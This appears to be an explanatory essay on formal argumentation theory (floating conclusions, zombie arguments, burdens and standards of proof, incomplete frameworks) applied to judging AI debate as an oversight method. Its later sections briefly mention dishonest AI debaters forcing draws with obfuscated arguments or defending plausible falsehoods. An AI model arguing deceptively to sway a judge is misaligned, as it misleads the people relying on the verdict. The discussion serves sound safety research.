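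Everything in the grounded extension is in the ideal extension, and everything in the ideal extension is skeptically accepted under preferred semantics. Computing the ideal extension is also easier than checking whether a single argument is skeptically accepted. The ideal extension is an attractive compromise for a judge who has to give reasons, but it doesn't help with claims like d.

### Same conclusion, different arguments

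In the delivery debate, both extensions contain the same argument d. Sometimes they contain different arguments for the same conclusion. Matthew Ginsberg's example, which Horty first heard as an objection from the audience at a 1987 conference, is again about Nixon:

- Nixon is a Quaker, so he is a dove, so he is politically extreme about the use of military force.
- Nixon is a Republican, so he is a hawk, so he is politically extreme about the use of military force.

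Nobody is both a hawk and a dove, so there are two extensions, Φ₁ and Φ₂, one for each line of reasoning. If we write concl(Φ) for the conclusions of the arguments in Φ, a skeptic can accept either

concl(Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂) or concl(Φ₁) ∩ concl(Φ₂).

If we intersect the arguments, we can conclude only that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, which we already knew. Intersecting the conclusions lets us also conclude that he is politically extreme. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called a conclusion like this, which is supported by conflicting arguments, a *floating conclusion*. *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018) calls the two policies skeptical and weakly skeptical consequence, respectively.

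The choice between them can depend on how someone draws the graph. Let c now be "there is no good reason to think Nixon extreme" and let d be "Nixon is extreme". The dove and hawk arguments each attack c, and c attacks d, which gives the delivery graph. Both extensions now contain the single argument d, so we accept it even if we intersect the arguments. Grounded semantics leaves the conclusion undecided in both drawings.

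In *Floating conclusions and zombie paths* (1991), Makinson and Schlechta argued for intersecting the extensions' conclusions. They called it an oversimplification to require a single argument that all the extensions share. Lynn Stein made a similar criticism of theories that accept conclusions only through accepted arguments. These theories must either accept an argument that isn't in every extension, or reject all such arguments and miss a conclusion that every extension supports.

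Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, add the technical reason that a procedure that builds one set of accepted arguments step by step doesn't record which choice each argument depends on. They report a proof by Schlechta that, under weak assumptions, no such procedure with a fixed, finite number of truth values always matches the intersection of the extensions.

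In the delivery graph, grounded semantics marks a and b undecided, but its three labels don't record that one of the two always wins. It would also mark them undecided if each were in a separate dispute with its own rival claim. Then a and b could both fail, so c would survive in one preferred extension and d would no longer be in all of them.

### The yacht

Horty objects to floating conclusions with a story about an inheritance. Your parents have half a million dollars each, and both will certainly die within a month. You want to buy a yacht that will be gone by the end of the month unless you reserve it with a large deposit. The balance is due in six weeks, and you can pay it only if you inherit at least half a million dollars by then. If you can't pay, you lose the deposit.

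Your brother and sister have both talked to your parents about their wills, and as far as anyone knows, neither has ever been wrong or lied. Your brother writes that he will get Father's money and you will get Mother's. Your sister writes that she will get Mother's money and you will get Father's. Each adds that you will therefore be fine financially. You can't find out more, because the wills are sealed, your siblings can't be reached and your parents are in a coma.

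There are two extensions, one for each letter, and you inherit half a million dollars in both. You should pay the deposit if you intersect the conclusions, but not if you intersect the arguments, because then you know only what your siblings wrote. Horty would not pay, and neither would most of the people he has described the case to. At least one letter is wrong, so both may be. Father may leave his money to your brother and Mother hers to your sister, in which case each sibling is right about their own inheritance and wrong about yours.

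Horty also argues that if only your brother had written, you could reasonably rely on his letter, as you rely on a bank officer who tells you that money has reached your account. If your sister's letter then arrives and should reduce your confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument. A skeptic can then consistently accept the unopposed conclusion and reject the floating one, which is all that Horty wants to show.

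But a contradictory letter doesn't always reduce confidence that you inherit something. Suppose that inheriting from both parents, from Father only, from Mother only and from neither are equally likely at first. Each sibling is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, and a wrong letter is equally likely to describe any of the three other possibilities. The chance that you inherit nothing is 3.3 percent after your brother's letter, and it falls to 1.8 percent after your sister's because both siblings would have to be wrong.

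The result changes if something might have misled both letter writers. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that both letters are worthless, perhaps because your parents told their children whatever would keep the peace. If the letters are worthless, each is equally likely to describe any of the four possibilities. The contradiction raises the chance that they are worthless to about 17 percent, and the chance that you inherit nothing from 4.4 percent after the first letter to 5.8 percent after the second. Horty's intuition therefore seems right only if the disagreement is evidence of a problem shared by both letters.

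One objection Horty considers is that each letter makes two separate claims, one about Father's money and one about Mother's. With four claims there are four extensions, and in one of them you inherit nothing, so the conclusion no longer holds in all of them. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", since it adjusts the input to get the desired output. The other objection is that the example works only because the deposit is large. If it were one dollar, many people would pay it. Horty replies that a logic would then have to grade conclusions by how well supported they are, instead of only separating those that follow from those that don't.

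### Prakken's reply

As with reinstatement, Prakken keeps the general pattern and says that the example leaves out an argument. In Prakken's version, each parent has told the two children incompatible things. We normally assume that people tell the truth about their intentions, but not if they have told different people different things. Once we add this argument, there are extensions in which neither parent leaves you anything.

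In another of Horty's examples, two spies tell a commander that the enemy has abandoned a strong position. One reports seeing the main force retreat through the mountains and only a decoy go along the river, while the other reports the reverse. The enemy may have sent out two decoys and stayed where it was. Prakken agrees with Horty that the commander should not attack, and proposes a general rule that a contradiction between two witnesses undercuts the testimony of both. The rule can have exceptions, so evidence that one witness is especially reliable could restore that witness's testimony.

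Undercutting both sources can reverse the verdict. If the judge adds to the delivery graph an unanswered argument u that the contradiction discredits both estimates, then u is in, a and b are out, c is in and d is out. The proponent, who previously won in every preferred extension, now loses.

Prakken thinks that sources can conflict without being discredited. For example, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Dutch and Norwegian people both tend to like ice skating, so he probably likes it either way. Our uncertainty about his nationality doesn't weaken the evidence about what Dutch and Norwegian people like. Similarly, a judge in court may have to choose between two readings of a law, but not if the defendant is liable under both.

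### Ten examples

The hidden argument explains why some floating conclusions are bad, but it doesn't give us a way to tell when such an argument exists. In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) look for a pattern in ten examples, some from earlier papers and some new. They judge that people intuitively accept four of the conclusions and reject six.

| Conflicting reasons | Shared conclusion | Verdict | Reason for rejection |
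|---|---|---|---|
| Rykkje is Dutch / Norwegian | He likes ice skating | Accept | – |
| Susan wants to study in Amsterdam / Utrecht | She will struggle to find housing | Accept | – |
| Witnesses say a cup is red / yellow | Its colour has a longer wavelength than blue | Accept | – |
| Mary's spouse is in Toronto / her job is in Vancouver | She lives in one of those cities | Accept | – |
| Carol's spouse and job are in College Park and Alexandria | She lives in one of those places | Reject | She may live in between |
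| Witnesses say a cup is red / yellow | It is a primary colour | Reject | It may be orange |
| Nixon is a hawk / a dove | He is politically extreme | Reject | He may be a moderate |
| Economists predict inflation / deflation | There will be a downturn | Reject | Prices may be stable, or the forecasts may be unreliable |
| The siblings' letters about the wills | You will inherit half a million dollars | Reject | The letters discredit each other |
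| Witnesses say Peter used a knife / a gun | Peter killed the victim | Reject | The witnesses discredit each other |

Schuster and colleagues propose accepting a floating conclusion by default, with two exceptions. The first applies when there is a plausible compromise between the conflicting claims and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the cup example, orange is a compromise between red and yellow. Orange isn't a primary colour, so the exception blocks the conclusion that the cup is a primary colour. It doesn't block the conclusion that the cup's colour has a longer wavelength than blue, because that is also true of orange. The second exception applies when the conflict undermines the sources themselves, not just the point they disagree on. In both cases, the conflicting claims may all be false.

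They reject several simpler explanations. One is that conflicting beliefs cancel each other out while conflicting desires do not, which would explain why Susan's housing problem differs from the economists' downturn. The ice-skating example counts against this, because it involves only beliefs and people still accept its conclusion. Hidden assumptions like Prakken's could account for many of the examples, but they don't explain why we sense a missing assumption about Carol and not about Mary.

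The evidence for the pattern is fairly weak. Schuster and colleagues informally asked people, mostly academics, and report that some changed their minds about Nixon after hearing the reasons for rejecting the conclusion. They also tested their explanation on the same ten examples they used to find it, and they don't expect their list of exceptions to be complete.

Intuition may not settle practical cases. Suppose the police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he says he bought it. Knowingly buying stolen goods is also a crime, so he may be guilty either way. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of the lesser crime, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed.

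### Zombie arguments

Makinson and Schlechta's other objection concerned *inheritance networks*, which contain links such as "Quakers are normally pacifists" and "Republicans are normally not pacifists". A line of reasoning is a path along these links. Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky had proposed building the accepted paths one link at a time and dropping a path as soon as it met an opposing path that was at least as strong.

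Prakken illustrates the problem with Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago:

- P: Dixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker.
- Q: Dixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican.
- Z: Dixon has no gun because he is a pacifist.
- G: Dixon has a gun because he lives in Chicago.

P and Q are equally strong, and Z is stronger than G. The step-by-step method drops both P and Q. It can't build Z without P, so nothing opposes G, and it concludes that Dixon has a gun. But the method leaves open whether Dixon is a pacifist, and if he is, he probably has no gun.

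Makinson and Schlechta called paths like Z *zombie paths*, because Z is not accepted but should still keep us from accepting G. In the 1992 paper, they describe a remedy that gives such paths a third truth value, "invalid but still destructive".

An argument in an attack graph can be labelled "undecided". For example, suppose P and Q attack each other, Q attacks Z because Z depends on P, and Z attacks G. The preferred extensions are {P, Z} and {Q, G}, and grounded semantics labels all four arguments undecided. Z is a zombie argument because it is undecided but still prevents G from being labelled "in".

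Prakken uses the example against Horty's deeper form of skepticism, which accepts that Dixon has a gun when a supposedly weaker form does not. Grounded semantics rejects floating conclusions without making this mistake, and so does accepting only the arguments that appear in every preferred extension of this graph.

However, Prakken's own treatment of the spies also removes a zombie. Suppose mountains are normally safe unless the enemy is in them. If the contradictory reports undercut each other completely, no evidence remains that the enemy is in the mountains, and the commander may conclude that they are safe. Prakken finds this reasonable because the reports have lost their credibility. I would still not send troops there, because a disputed report may be too weak to show where the enemy is but strong enough to make it wrong to assume that the mountains are empty.

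### Spreading or containing a conflict

A rule is *ambiguity propagating* if an unresolved conflict casts doubt on the claims that depend on it, and *ambiguity blocking* if the doubt does not spread to those claims. Dung's four semantics propagate ambiguity, because a claim with an undecided attacker can never be labelled *in*. The standard version of defeasible logic blocks it.

Dondio (2019), in *Weakly-admissible Semantics and the Propagation of Ambiguity in Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, argues that blocking is sometimes better. Suppose two witnesses accuse a defendant but contradict each other, and each account attacks the presumption of innocence. Under preferred semantics, the presumption is still out in both extensions, while grounded semantics leaves it undecided. Blocking ignores both accounts and accepts the presumption, as a criminal court might under its standard of proof.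 Dondio suggests blocking when being wrong does more harm than being right does good. An everyday example is a teacher who believes a good student's weak excuse for being late.

To represent this in an attack graph, *Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking* (Dondio and Longo, 2021) relaxes only one of the conditions for a complete labelling. An argument with undecided attackers may be labelled "in" instead of "undecided", provided none of its attackers is "in".

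The delivery graph has five such labellings, three of which are the ordinary complete ones. In the fourth, a and b are undecided, c is in despite their attacks, and d is out. In the fifth, a, b and c are all undecided, and d is in because the undecided label stops spreading one step later. The relaxed conditions allow blocking but don't determine where it happens. *Beyond reasonable doubt* describes a stricter version that keeps the undecided label within the strongly connected component where it arose. If the judge is undecided between the estimates, this version accepts c and rejects d.

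The same graph can therefore give the proponent a win under skeptical acceptance, no verdict under grounded semantics and a loss under blocking.

Under the relaxed conditions, a computer can quickly check whether some labelling accepts a claim. It starts from the grounded labelling, marks the claim in, and works out what else must be in or out. If this produces no contradiction, some labelling accepts the claim. This check can be very hard for complete labellings, because the computer may have to search for other arguments to defend the claim. Removing the need for defenders also makes credulous acceptance an even weaker test. In the delivery debate, all four claims now pass it, including the root claim and the objection to it.

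Blocking ambiguity treats c as a default, like the presumption of innocence, even though the opponent has offered no evidence for the fifth week. There are good reasons to presume innocence when the evidence is unclear, but none to presume that a passport will come at the one time when nobody is home. So the judge should block ambiguity only to protect a claim that deserves to stand by default.

The claim c is not tenable in the game that Andrews and colleagues propose, because someone defending it against either the two-week or the eight-week estimate would have to cite the other, which also contradicts c. In *Non-Admissibility in Abstract Argumentation*, Dvorák, Rienstra and colleagues compare blocking with the weak semantics that discount self-defeating attackers, and propose a version of blocking that combines features of both.

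### Two incompatible routes to one answer

The last-unrefuted rule handles the delivery debate badly. The proponent states d, the opponent objects with c, and the proponent cites the courier's two weeks. The opponent then cites the passport office's eight weeks. If the proponent can't repeat the courier's estimate, the opponent has made the last unrefuted claim and wins. But a delivery time of eight weeks also refutes the opponent's own objection about the fifth week. Requiring each debater's claims to be consistent would prevent this win, because an opponent who had stated c could not then cite the passport office's estimate.

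Consistency alone doesn't show that d is right, though. The true figure could be five weeks, between the estimates of two and eight, and home delivery would then fail. This is the compromise exception, and without further evidence the judge should not accept d merely because both extensions contain it. Nor should the judge accept c, since delivery in the fifth week is possible but not established. Grounded semantics leaves d undecided, which is the most reasonable verdict here.

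The proponent can strengthen the case by stating the missing assumption as a separate claim. Let e be "the passport will take either less than four weeks or more than six", with evidence that the courier and the passport office are describing two different services and that nothing comes in between. Then e attacks c whichever estimate applies to this traveller. If the opponent has no answer, e is in, c is out and d is in, even under grounded semantics. The opponent can answer by finding a passport that arrived in the fifth week, which gives the debaters something specific to dispute.

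Horty's diagnosis of floating conclusions supports asking for such a claim. In ordinary logic, if B or C is true and each implies A, then A follows. Accepting a floating conclusion resembles this inference but assumes that one of the extensions is correct. In a mathematical debate, that assumption may be easy to prove. For example, a debater can prove a result for even numbers by one method and for odd numbers by another, and the result then holds for any whole number because every whole number is even or odd.

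An honest proponent should assert e and offer the two delivery estimates only as possibilities. A debater who asserts both that delivery takes two weeks and that it takes eight has said something false. Under the 2019 rules, where the judge assumes that one debater makes only true claims, that could be enough to lose the debate.

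## Turning an undecided claim into a verdict

Even if the root claim is undecided, the debate has to end somehow. Its verdict has two uses: it answers someone's question, and in training it determines how the two debaters share the reward. The judge has six options:

- *The proponent loses.* The judge treats the root claim as false, and so may reject a true claim.
- *The opponent loses.* The judge treats the root claim as true, and so may accept a false one.
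- *A coin flip.* The judge risks both mistakes and adds noise to the rewards.
- *A draw.* Each debater gets half the reward, which is what a coin flip would give them on average. The risk is that a losing debater will play for a draw.
- *No answer.* The judge says nothing false, but whoever asked the question gets no help.
- *More debate.* This takes time and may settle nothing, so the judge still needs another option to fall back on.

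### What each mistake costs

In the three-claim Bali graph, the trip depends on whether the courier or the passport office is right about the delivery time. Suppose the courier is right with probability 0.7 and the passport office with probability 0.3, the figures that Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, use for a similar standoff. Suppose also that:

- after a wrong yes, the traveller loses a ticket worth 1,000 dollars;
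- after a wrong no, the traveller misses a holiday, a loss we can put at 400 dollars;
- without an answer, the traveller pays 100 dollars extra for a refundable ticket.

| Option | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Opponent loses (yes) | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Proponent loses (no) | 0.7 × 400 = 280 |
| Coin flip | (300 + 280) / 2 = 290 |
| Draw or no answer | 100 |

A coin flip can never beat the better of the two fixed rules, because its expected loss is the average of theirs. Here, giving no answer has a much lower expected loss than either fixed rule or the coin flip.

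Another round of debate could be better still. If it pointed the judge to the right estimate 95 percent of the time, the expected cost of mistakes would fall to 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 400 = 29 dollars, so the round would be worth holding if it cost less than 71 dollars. If the round were right only 80 percent of the time, the judge should say yes when it favours the courier and still give no answer when it favours the passport office. The expected cost would then be 98 dollars, so the round would be worth only 2 dollars.

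With these costs, the judge should say yes if the probability that the traveller can go is above 0.9, say no if it is below 0.25, and otherwise give no answer. A judge who has to choose between yes and no should say yes only if the probability is above

cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no) = 1,000 / 1,400 ≈ 0.71.

The proponent should therefore lose at 0.7, even though the root claim is probably true. If we swapped the severities of the two mistakes, the threshold would be about 0.29 and the opponent should lose.

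### Who loses when doubt remains

Courts usually have to decide for one side, so the law settles in advance who loses if doubt remains. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. A party who offers too little loses the issue as a matter of law.
- The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses an issue if the judge or jury is still not convinced once all the evidence is in.
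- The *tactical burden* falls on whoever would probably lose if no more evidence came in.

In a murder trial, the prosecution has the burdens of production and persuasion for the killing and the intent. If the accused pleads self-defence, the defence has to produce some evidence for it, but the prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. Suppose a witness says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The prosecution now risks losing, so it calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. Now the defence risks losing, so it replies that this witness is a friend of the victim. The tactical burden has moved back and forth, but the burden of persuasion has stayed with the prosecution.

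In an argument graph, a party meets the burden of persuasion if its argument is labelled "in" at the end of the debate. If we use grounded semantics and the proponent loses whenever the root claim is undecided, the proponent has the burden of persuasion on every issue, because the opponent wins if a single doubt about the root claim remains.

This gives the wrong result in some civil cases. Suppose a plaintiff proves that the defendant accepted an offer, the defendant says she was insane at the time, and the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced. Grounded semantics leaves it undecided whether there was a contract, so the plaintiff would lose. But the defendant has the legal burden of persuading the court that she was insane, so the plaintiff should win. We therefore have to assign the burden separately for each claim.

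Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, call a burden like the defendant's *inverted*. The *default* burden covers the main claim and whatever a party says to support it. A party that fails to meet a default burden leaves its claim unproved, but when it fails to meet an inverted one, the court treats the opposite claim as established.

### Relabelling the undecided claims

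Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, turn this idea into a two-stage labelling procedure. The first stage computes the grounded labelling. The second keeps every "in" and "out" label and uses the burdens of persuasion to revise the undecided ones. An undecided argument that carries a burden is relabelled "out" if any step leading to it is still in doubt, or if it does not outrank a counterargument that is not "out". The counterargument can then be relabelled "in", even if its premises are uncertain.

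In the Bali debate, if the opponent has to prove that the passport will be late, the passport office's estimate is out and the traveller should go. If the proponent has to prove that it will arrive in time, the courier's estimate is out and the traveller should stay at home. The graph and the evidence are the same in both cases.

Calegari and Sartor's main example is a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice. The doctor was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence about whether she did is balanced. Under grounded semantics, everything except the harm to the patient is undecided. Italian law requires the doctor to prove that she was not negligent, so the second stage labels the claim that she was negligent "in", and she is liable. She is liable even if the patient has the burden of proving liability, because the procedure settles the narrower dispute about negligence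 first.

The court can find the doctor negligent while it remains undecided whether she followed the guidelines. Calegari and Sartor also define a way to complete the labelling, which would add that she did not. For an AI debate it seems better to leave such claims undecided, at least if anyone will reuse them, because a rule about who loses can justify finding against the doctor without providing evidence about what she did.

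A burden of persuasion doesn't always produce consistent labels. Calegari and Sartor give an example in which a claim leads in two steps to its own negation. If the claim carries the burden, the labelling can't be completed, so a judge who wants a full set of labels needs another fallback.

### Standards of proof

The burden of persuasion determines who has to convince the judge, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the case has to be. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) attach a standard to each statement and weigh the arguments for and against it. An argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold. The 2007 model has three standards. A later version, which Prakken and Sartor describe, has stricter ones that use numerical weights.

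Suppose the statement is "the passport will arrive in time". The courier's argument for it has weight 0.7, and the passport office's argument against it has weight 0.3. These weights measure the arguments' strength and need not be probabilities. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Standard | What the statement needs | Met here? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one defensible argument for it | Yes |
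| Best argument, or preponderance of the evidence | A defensible argument for it that outweighs every one against it | Yes |
| Dialectical validity | A defensible argument for it and none against it | No |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The best argument, with a weight above 0.6 and a lead of more than 0.3 | Yes |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and no argument against it with a weight of 0.2 or more | No |

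The scintilla of evidence standard can't settle a standoff because both opposing statements meet it. If the two arguments had equal weight, neither statement would meet any of the other standards.

Carneades nevertheless marks every statement either acceptable or not acceptable, and never undecided. This is possible partly because its graphs may not contain cycles. The doubt about the passport still has to count against someone, and the type of premise determines whom:

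- An *ordinary premise* needs support. If the case for Bali has the ordinary premise that the passport will arrive in time, equal evidence defeats it.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it, and then it needs support like an ordinary premise.
- An *exception* counts against an argument only if the exception is itself acceptable. If a late passport is an exception to the case for Bali, equal evidence leaves that case standing.

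In the 2007 Carneades model of the murder trial, the standard for self-defence changes once the defence has produced its evidence. The claim of self-defence then stands unless the prosecution has the better argument against it. Prakken and Sartor object that Carneades users have to represent the same dispute differently at different stages. They prefer to build the standard into the rule for which attacks succeed. In their example, "beyond reasonable doubt" requires one argument to outweigh the other by more than 0.8. The prosecution proves that there was no self-defence if its argument has weight 0.95 and the defence's has 0.05. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the arguments defeat each other and the doubt remains.

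### Standards without weights

Atkinson and Bench-Capon try to match legal standards to the semantics of attack graphs:

- A claim in the grounded extension is proved *beyond doubt*.
- A claim in every preferred extension is proved *beyond reasonable doubt*.
- A claim in at least one preferred extension has a *scintilla of evidence*.

A plain attack graph has no equivalent of the balance of probabilities, because it contains no information about which of two rival extensions is more likely to be right. A judge who has probabilities for the claims, as in the travel example, can use them to supply that information. Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubt that such probabilities are usually available, and suggest ranking the sources by credibility instead.

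They also warn that the probabilities of two rival claims may not add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, a claim that follows from either has a probability of only 0.9, because there is a third possibility nobody has mentioned. They think grounded semantics is probably safer in such cases, which is another reason to leave the home-delivery debate undecided.

Wu and Caminada interpret "beyond reasonable doubt" more strictly than Atkinson and Bench-Capon do. When one witness says the suspect used a knife and another says a gun, every preferred extension supports guilt. That could be enough to convict by Atkinson and Bench-Capon's standard, but not by Wu and Caminada's, because a reasonable person could also believe neither witness. Wu and Caminada's standard seems better for a criminal trial, where the two accounts may discredit each other.

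### Six statuses for a claim

Wu and Caminada's standard comes from a finer classification of claims. They collect all the labels that a claim receives in the different complete labellings and call this set its *justification status*. There are six possibilities:

| Labels the claim can have | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| in | Strong accept | The root claim in the seven-argument Bali tree |
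| in, undecided | Weak accept | The case for home delivery |
| in, out, undecided | Undetermined borderline | The root claim in the three-claim Bali graph |
| undecided | Determined borderline | Each testimony in the circle of three witnesses |
| out, undecided | Weak reject | The objection that the passport will come in the fifth week |
| out | Strong reject | The objection about rain in the seven-argument tree |

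If one complete labelling marks a claim "in" and another marks it "out", a third, the grounded labelling, leaves it undecided. This is because the grounded extension can contain neither the claim nor any of its attackers.

To find a claim's status, a computer first checks whether the grounded extension contains or attacks it. If it does neither, the computer checks whether any admissible set contains the claim and whether any attacks it. The claim is a weak accept if at least one admissible set contains it and none attacks it, and a weak reject if at least one attacks it and none contains it.

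Grounded semantics labels all four middle statuses undecided, but a judge can often use the finer statuses to pick a winner without a burden of proof. For example, in the debate where the proponent needs both delivery estimates to answer two objections, the root claim that the traveller should go to Bali is a weak reject. No reasonable position accepts the claim, so a judge who has to choose should favour the opponent. By the same reasoning, the proponent should win if the root claim is a weak accept. Only the two borderline statuses need a separate rule for ties.

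A weak accept may still not be enough to act on. Wu and Caminada suggest that it might be enough for deciding whether to take a friend to the ice rink, but not for sending someone to prison. In the travel example, the judge can compare the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from giving no answer.

### Ties in AI debate

When debaters can answer freely, both may choose the right answer. Picking the winner by coin flip then does no harm to whoever asked the question, but it gives the debaters little to learn from. Some debate researchers have considered awarding ties to the first player. The second player can then win only by giving a different answer, and if the first player has already taken the best one, the second has to defend a plausible falsehood.

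This rule keeps the debaters disagreeing, but a judge who knows it has a reason to trust the first player before hearing any arguments. Hiding who answered first would help, unless the judge can guess it from the answers. Assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other is another solution, but it works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. Ties may also do little harm to training, since a debater who gets nothing from a tie can still explore strategies that might win.

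The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues avoid ties because the judge must choose between the claim alone and the claim with the objection. When the evidence is uncertain, the result can depend on how the opponent words the objection. Suppose the proponent claims that the passport will arrive in time, which has probability 0.7. The objection "it will take eight weeks" is probably false and should lose. The objection "the passport office quotes eight weeks, so it may be late" is true and useful, and should win. An opponent who only has to raise doubt therefore has a much easier task than one who has to prove the claim false.

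*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is trained through prover-estimator debate. This protocol returns no answer if a question is unstable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities could change the answer. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the protocol could be safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

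In earlier protocols, they note, a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate aims to make such arguments lose.

The protocol's usefulness depends on how many research questions are stable, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to show that most are. They suggest it might be possible to turn an unstable line of reasoning into a stable one that gives the same answers. An unanswered question is a small problem if a human researcher can take it over, but a bigger one if the company relies on the agent because no human can.

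The agent's finished research papers carry a heavy burden of persuasion. A separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a sound paper passes each debate with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.1. If the debates are independent, requiring three passes would let through one in a thousand flawed papers but reject about 27 percent of sound ones. But the same model takes part in every debate, so it may miss the same flaw each time.

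## Verdicts on debates that are only partly explored

Even three debates about the same research paper cover only a small part of what the debaters could have said about it. If nobody attacked a claim in the transcript, there may be no good attack on it, or the debaters may not have raised one. An ordinary argumentation framework can't represent this difference, because a missing arrow always means there is no attack.

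### Possible and necessary acceptance

*Incomplete argumentation frameworks* keep the two cases apart. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, sort both arguments and attacks into certain ones, which exist, and uncertain ones, which may or may not. A *completion* settles every uncertainty one way or the other, which leaves an ordinary framework. If A and A? are the certain and uncertain arguments, and att and att? are the certain and uncertain attacks, a completion is any framework (A*, att*) with

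A ⊆ A* ⊆ A ∪ A?

att↓A* ⊆ att* ⊆ (att ∪ att?)↓A*

where ↓A* keeps only the attacks between members of A*. A certain attack therefore disappears if either of its two arguments does, but otherwise it is in every completion.

Take a short debate about Bali in which nobody has yet looked into D or E:

- R, the root claim: the traveller should go to Bali.
- B attacks R: the passport will not arrive in time.
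- C attacks B: the expedited service takes only two weeks.
- D (uncertain) attacks C: the passport office has suspended the expedited service.
- E (uncertain) attacks B: the office issues emergency passports on the spot.

| Completion | Arguments labelled in | Root claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither D nor E | C, R | accepted |
| D only | B, D | rejected |
| E only | C, E, R | accepted |
| Both D and E | D, E, R | accepted |

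A claim is *possibly accepted* if at least one completion accepts it, and *necessarily accepted* if they all do. R is possibly but not necessarily accepted, because it is not accepted when D exists without E. None of these graphs has a cycle, so the choice of semantics makes no difference. If there were cycles, the judge would also have to choose between credulous and skeptical acceptance within each completion.

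The last-unrefuted rule in effect picks one completion. If the debate stops after C, the proponent wins, as if neither D nor E existed. If the opponent has time to play D, the opponent wins, as if E did not exist. E may well exist, but the proponent has already answered B with C, and a debate limited to a single line of argument doesn't let the proponent go back and answer B differently.

The proponent wins in three of the four completions, but this doesn't make R 75 percent likely to stand. If there is a 0.5 probability that the office has suspended the service, and an independent 0.1 probability that it issues emergency passports, R stands with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Incomplete frameworks leave out such probabilities, so they suit a judge who has no basis for estimating them.

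They can also represent disagreement among several judges about which replies succeed. Baumeister and colleagues describe combining different people's graphs by treating whatever appears in all of them as certain and the rest as uncertain. The completions then include each judge's graph, but also mixtures that no judge believes. Necessary acceptance must hold in those mixtures too, so it is a stricter standard than a unanimous verdict.

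Each uncertain argument can double the number of completions, so twenty of them can give about a million. Baumeister and colleagues show that possible acceptance is as hard as satisfiability even under grounded semantics, which is normally quick to compute. But on a tree, one pass from the bottom up is enough to decide it. For each claim, we record whether it can be in and whether it can be out. It can be out if at least one attacker can exist and be in, and it can be in if every attacker can be out or absent. This works because no uncertain argument appears on two branches, so a choice on one branch never restricts the others.

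### When more debate cannot change the verdict

A claim is *stable* if it has the same label in every completion. (This is unrelated to stable extensions.) Mailly and Rossit (2020) applied this idea to attack graphs in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*. One use is in negotiation, where an agent can stop bargaining and accept an offer once nothing it might still learn would change its decision.

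Stability is an attractive stopping rule for debates too. If someone establishes E, B is out whatever happens to C, so R is stable and the judge can stop. Ruling out D also makes R stable. To secure a win, the opponent needs to establish that D exists and that E does not. A claim can also be stably undecided, in which case another round won't change the result and the judge should turn to a burden of proof or give no answer.

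If the verdict isn't stable yet, the debaters need to know what to investigate. In *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, Odekerken, Borg and Bex call a finding *relevant* to a label if it belongs to some minimal set of findings that would make the label stable. They prove that adding an uncertain argument is relevant to getting R accepted exactly when we can settle everything else so that R is accepted with the argument but not without it.

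In the example, establishing E and ruling out D are relevant to getting R accepted. Establishing D and ruling out E are relevant to getting it rejected. Once someone establishes E, neither side has any reason to ask about the expedited service.

Relevance doesn't determine which question the debaters should ask first. With the probabilities above, a single check of D settles the verdict half the time, so debaters who start with D need 1.5 checks on average. If they start with E, they need 1.9.

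A system that takes reports of online trade fraud has used stability to avoid unnecessary questions since September 2019. Hundreds of people use it every day, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex. It works with arguments built from premises and rules. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, studies this setting in more general form. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends relevance from single arguments to sets, which would help a judge who has to defend a whole position and not just a verdict.

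A fraud report involves a limited list of facts that someone might still supply, but an open-ended debate has no such list. If we allow for an unknown attack on any claim, some completion always contains an unanswered attack on R, so R can never be stably accepted. If we consider only attacks that the debaters have thought of, stability is achievable, but the verdict then depends on how well they searched for attacks.

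### What silence is worth

AI debate relies on the opponent to do the searching. If a strong opponent had a chance to attack a claim and didn't, the judge infers that there was probably no good attack. Let p be the probability, before the debate, that a good attack exists, and let s be the probability that the opponent finds and uses it if it does. If the opponent stays silent, the probability that a good attack exists becomes

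p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 0.5 and s is 0.9, silence reduces the probability from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If s is 0.2, silence reduces it only to about 44 percent.

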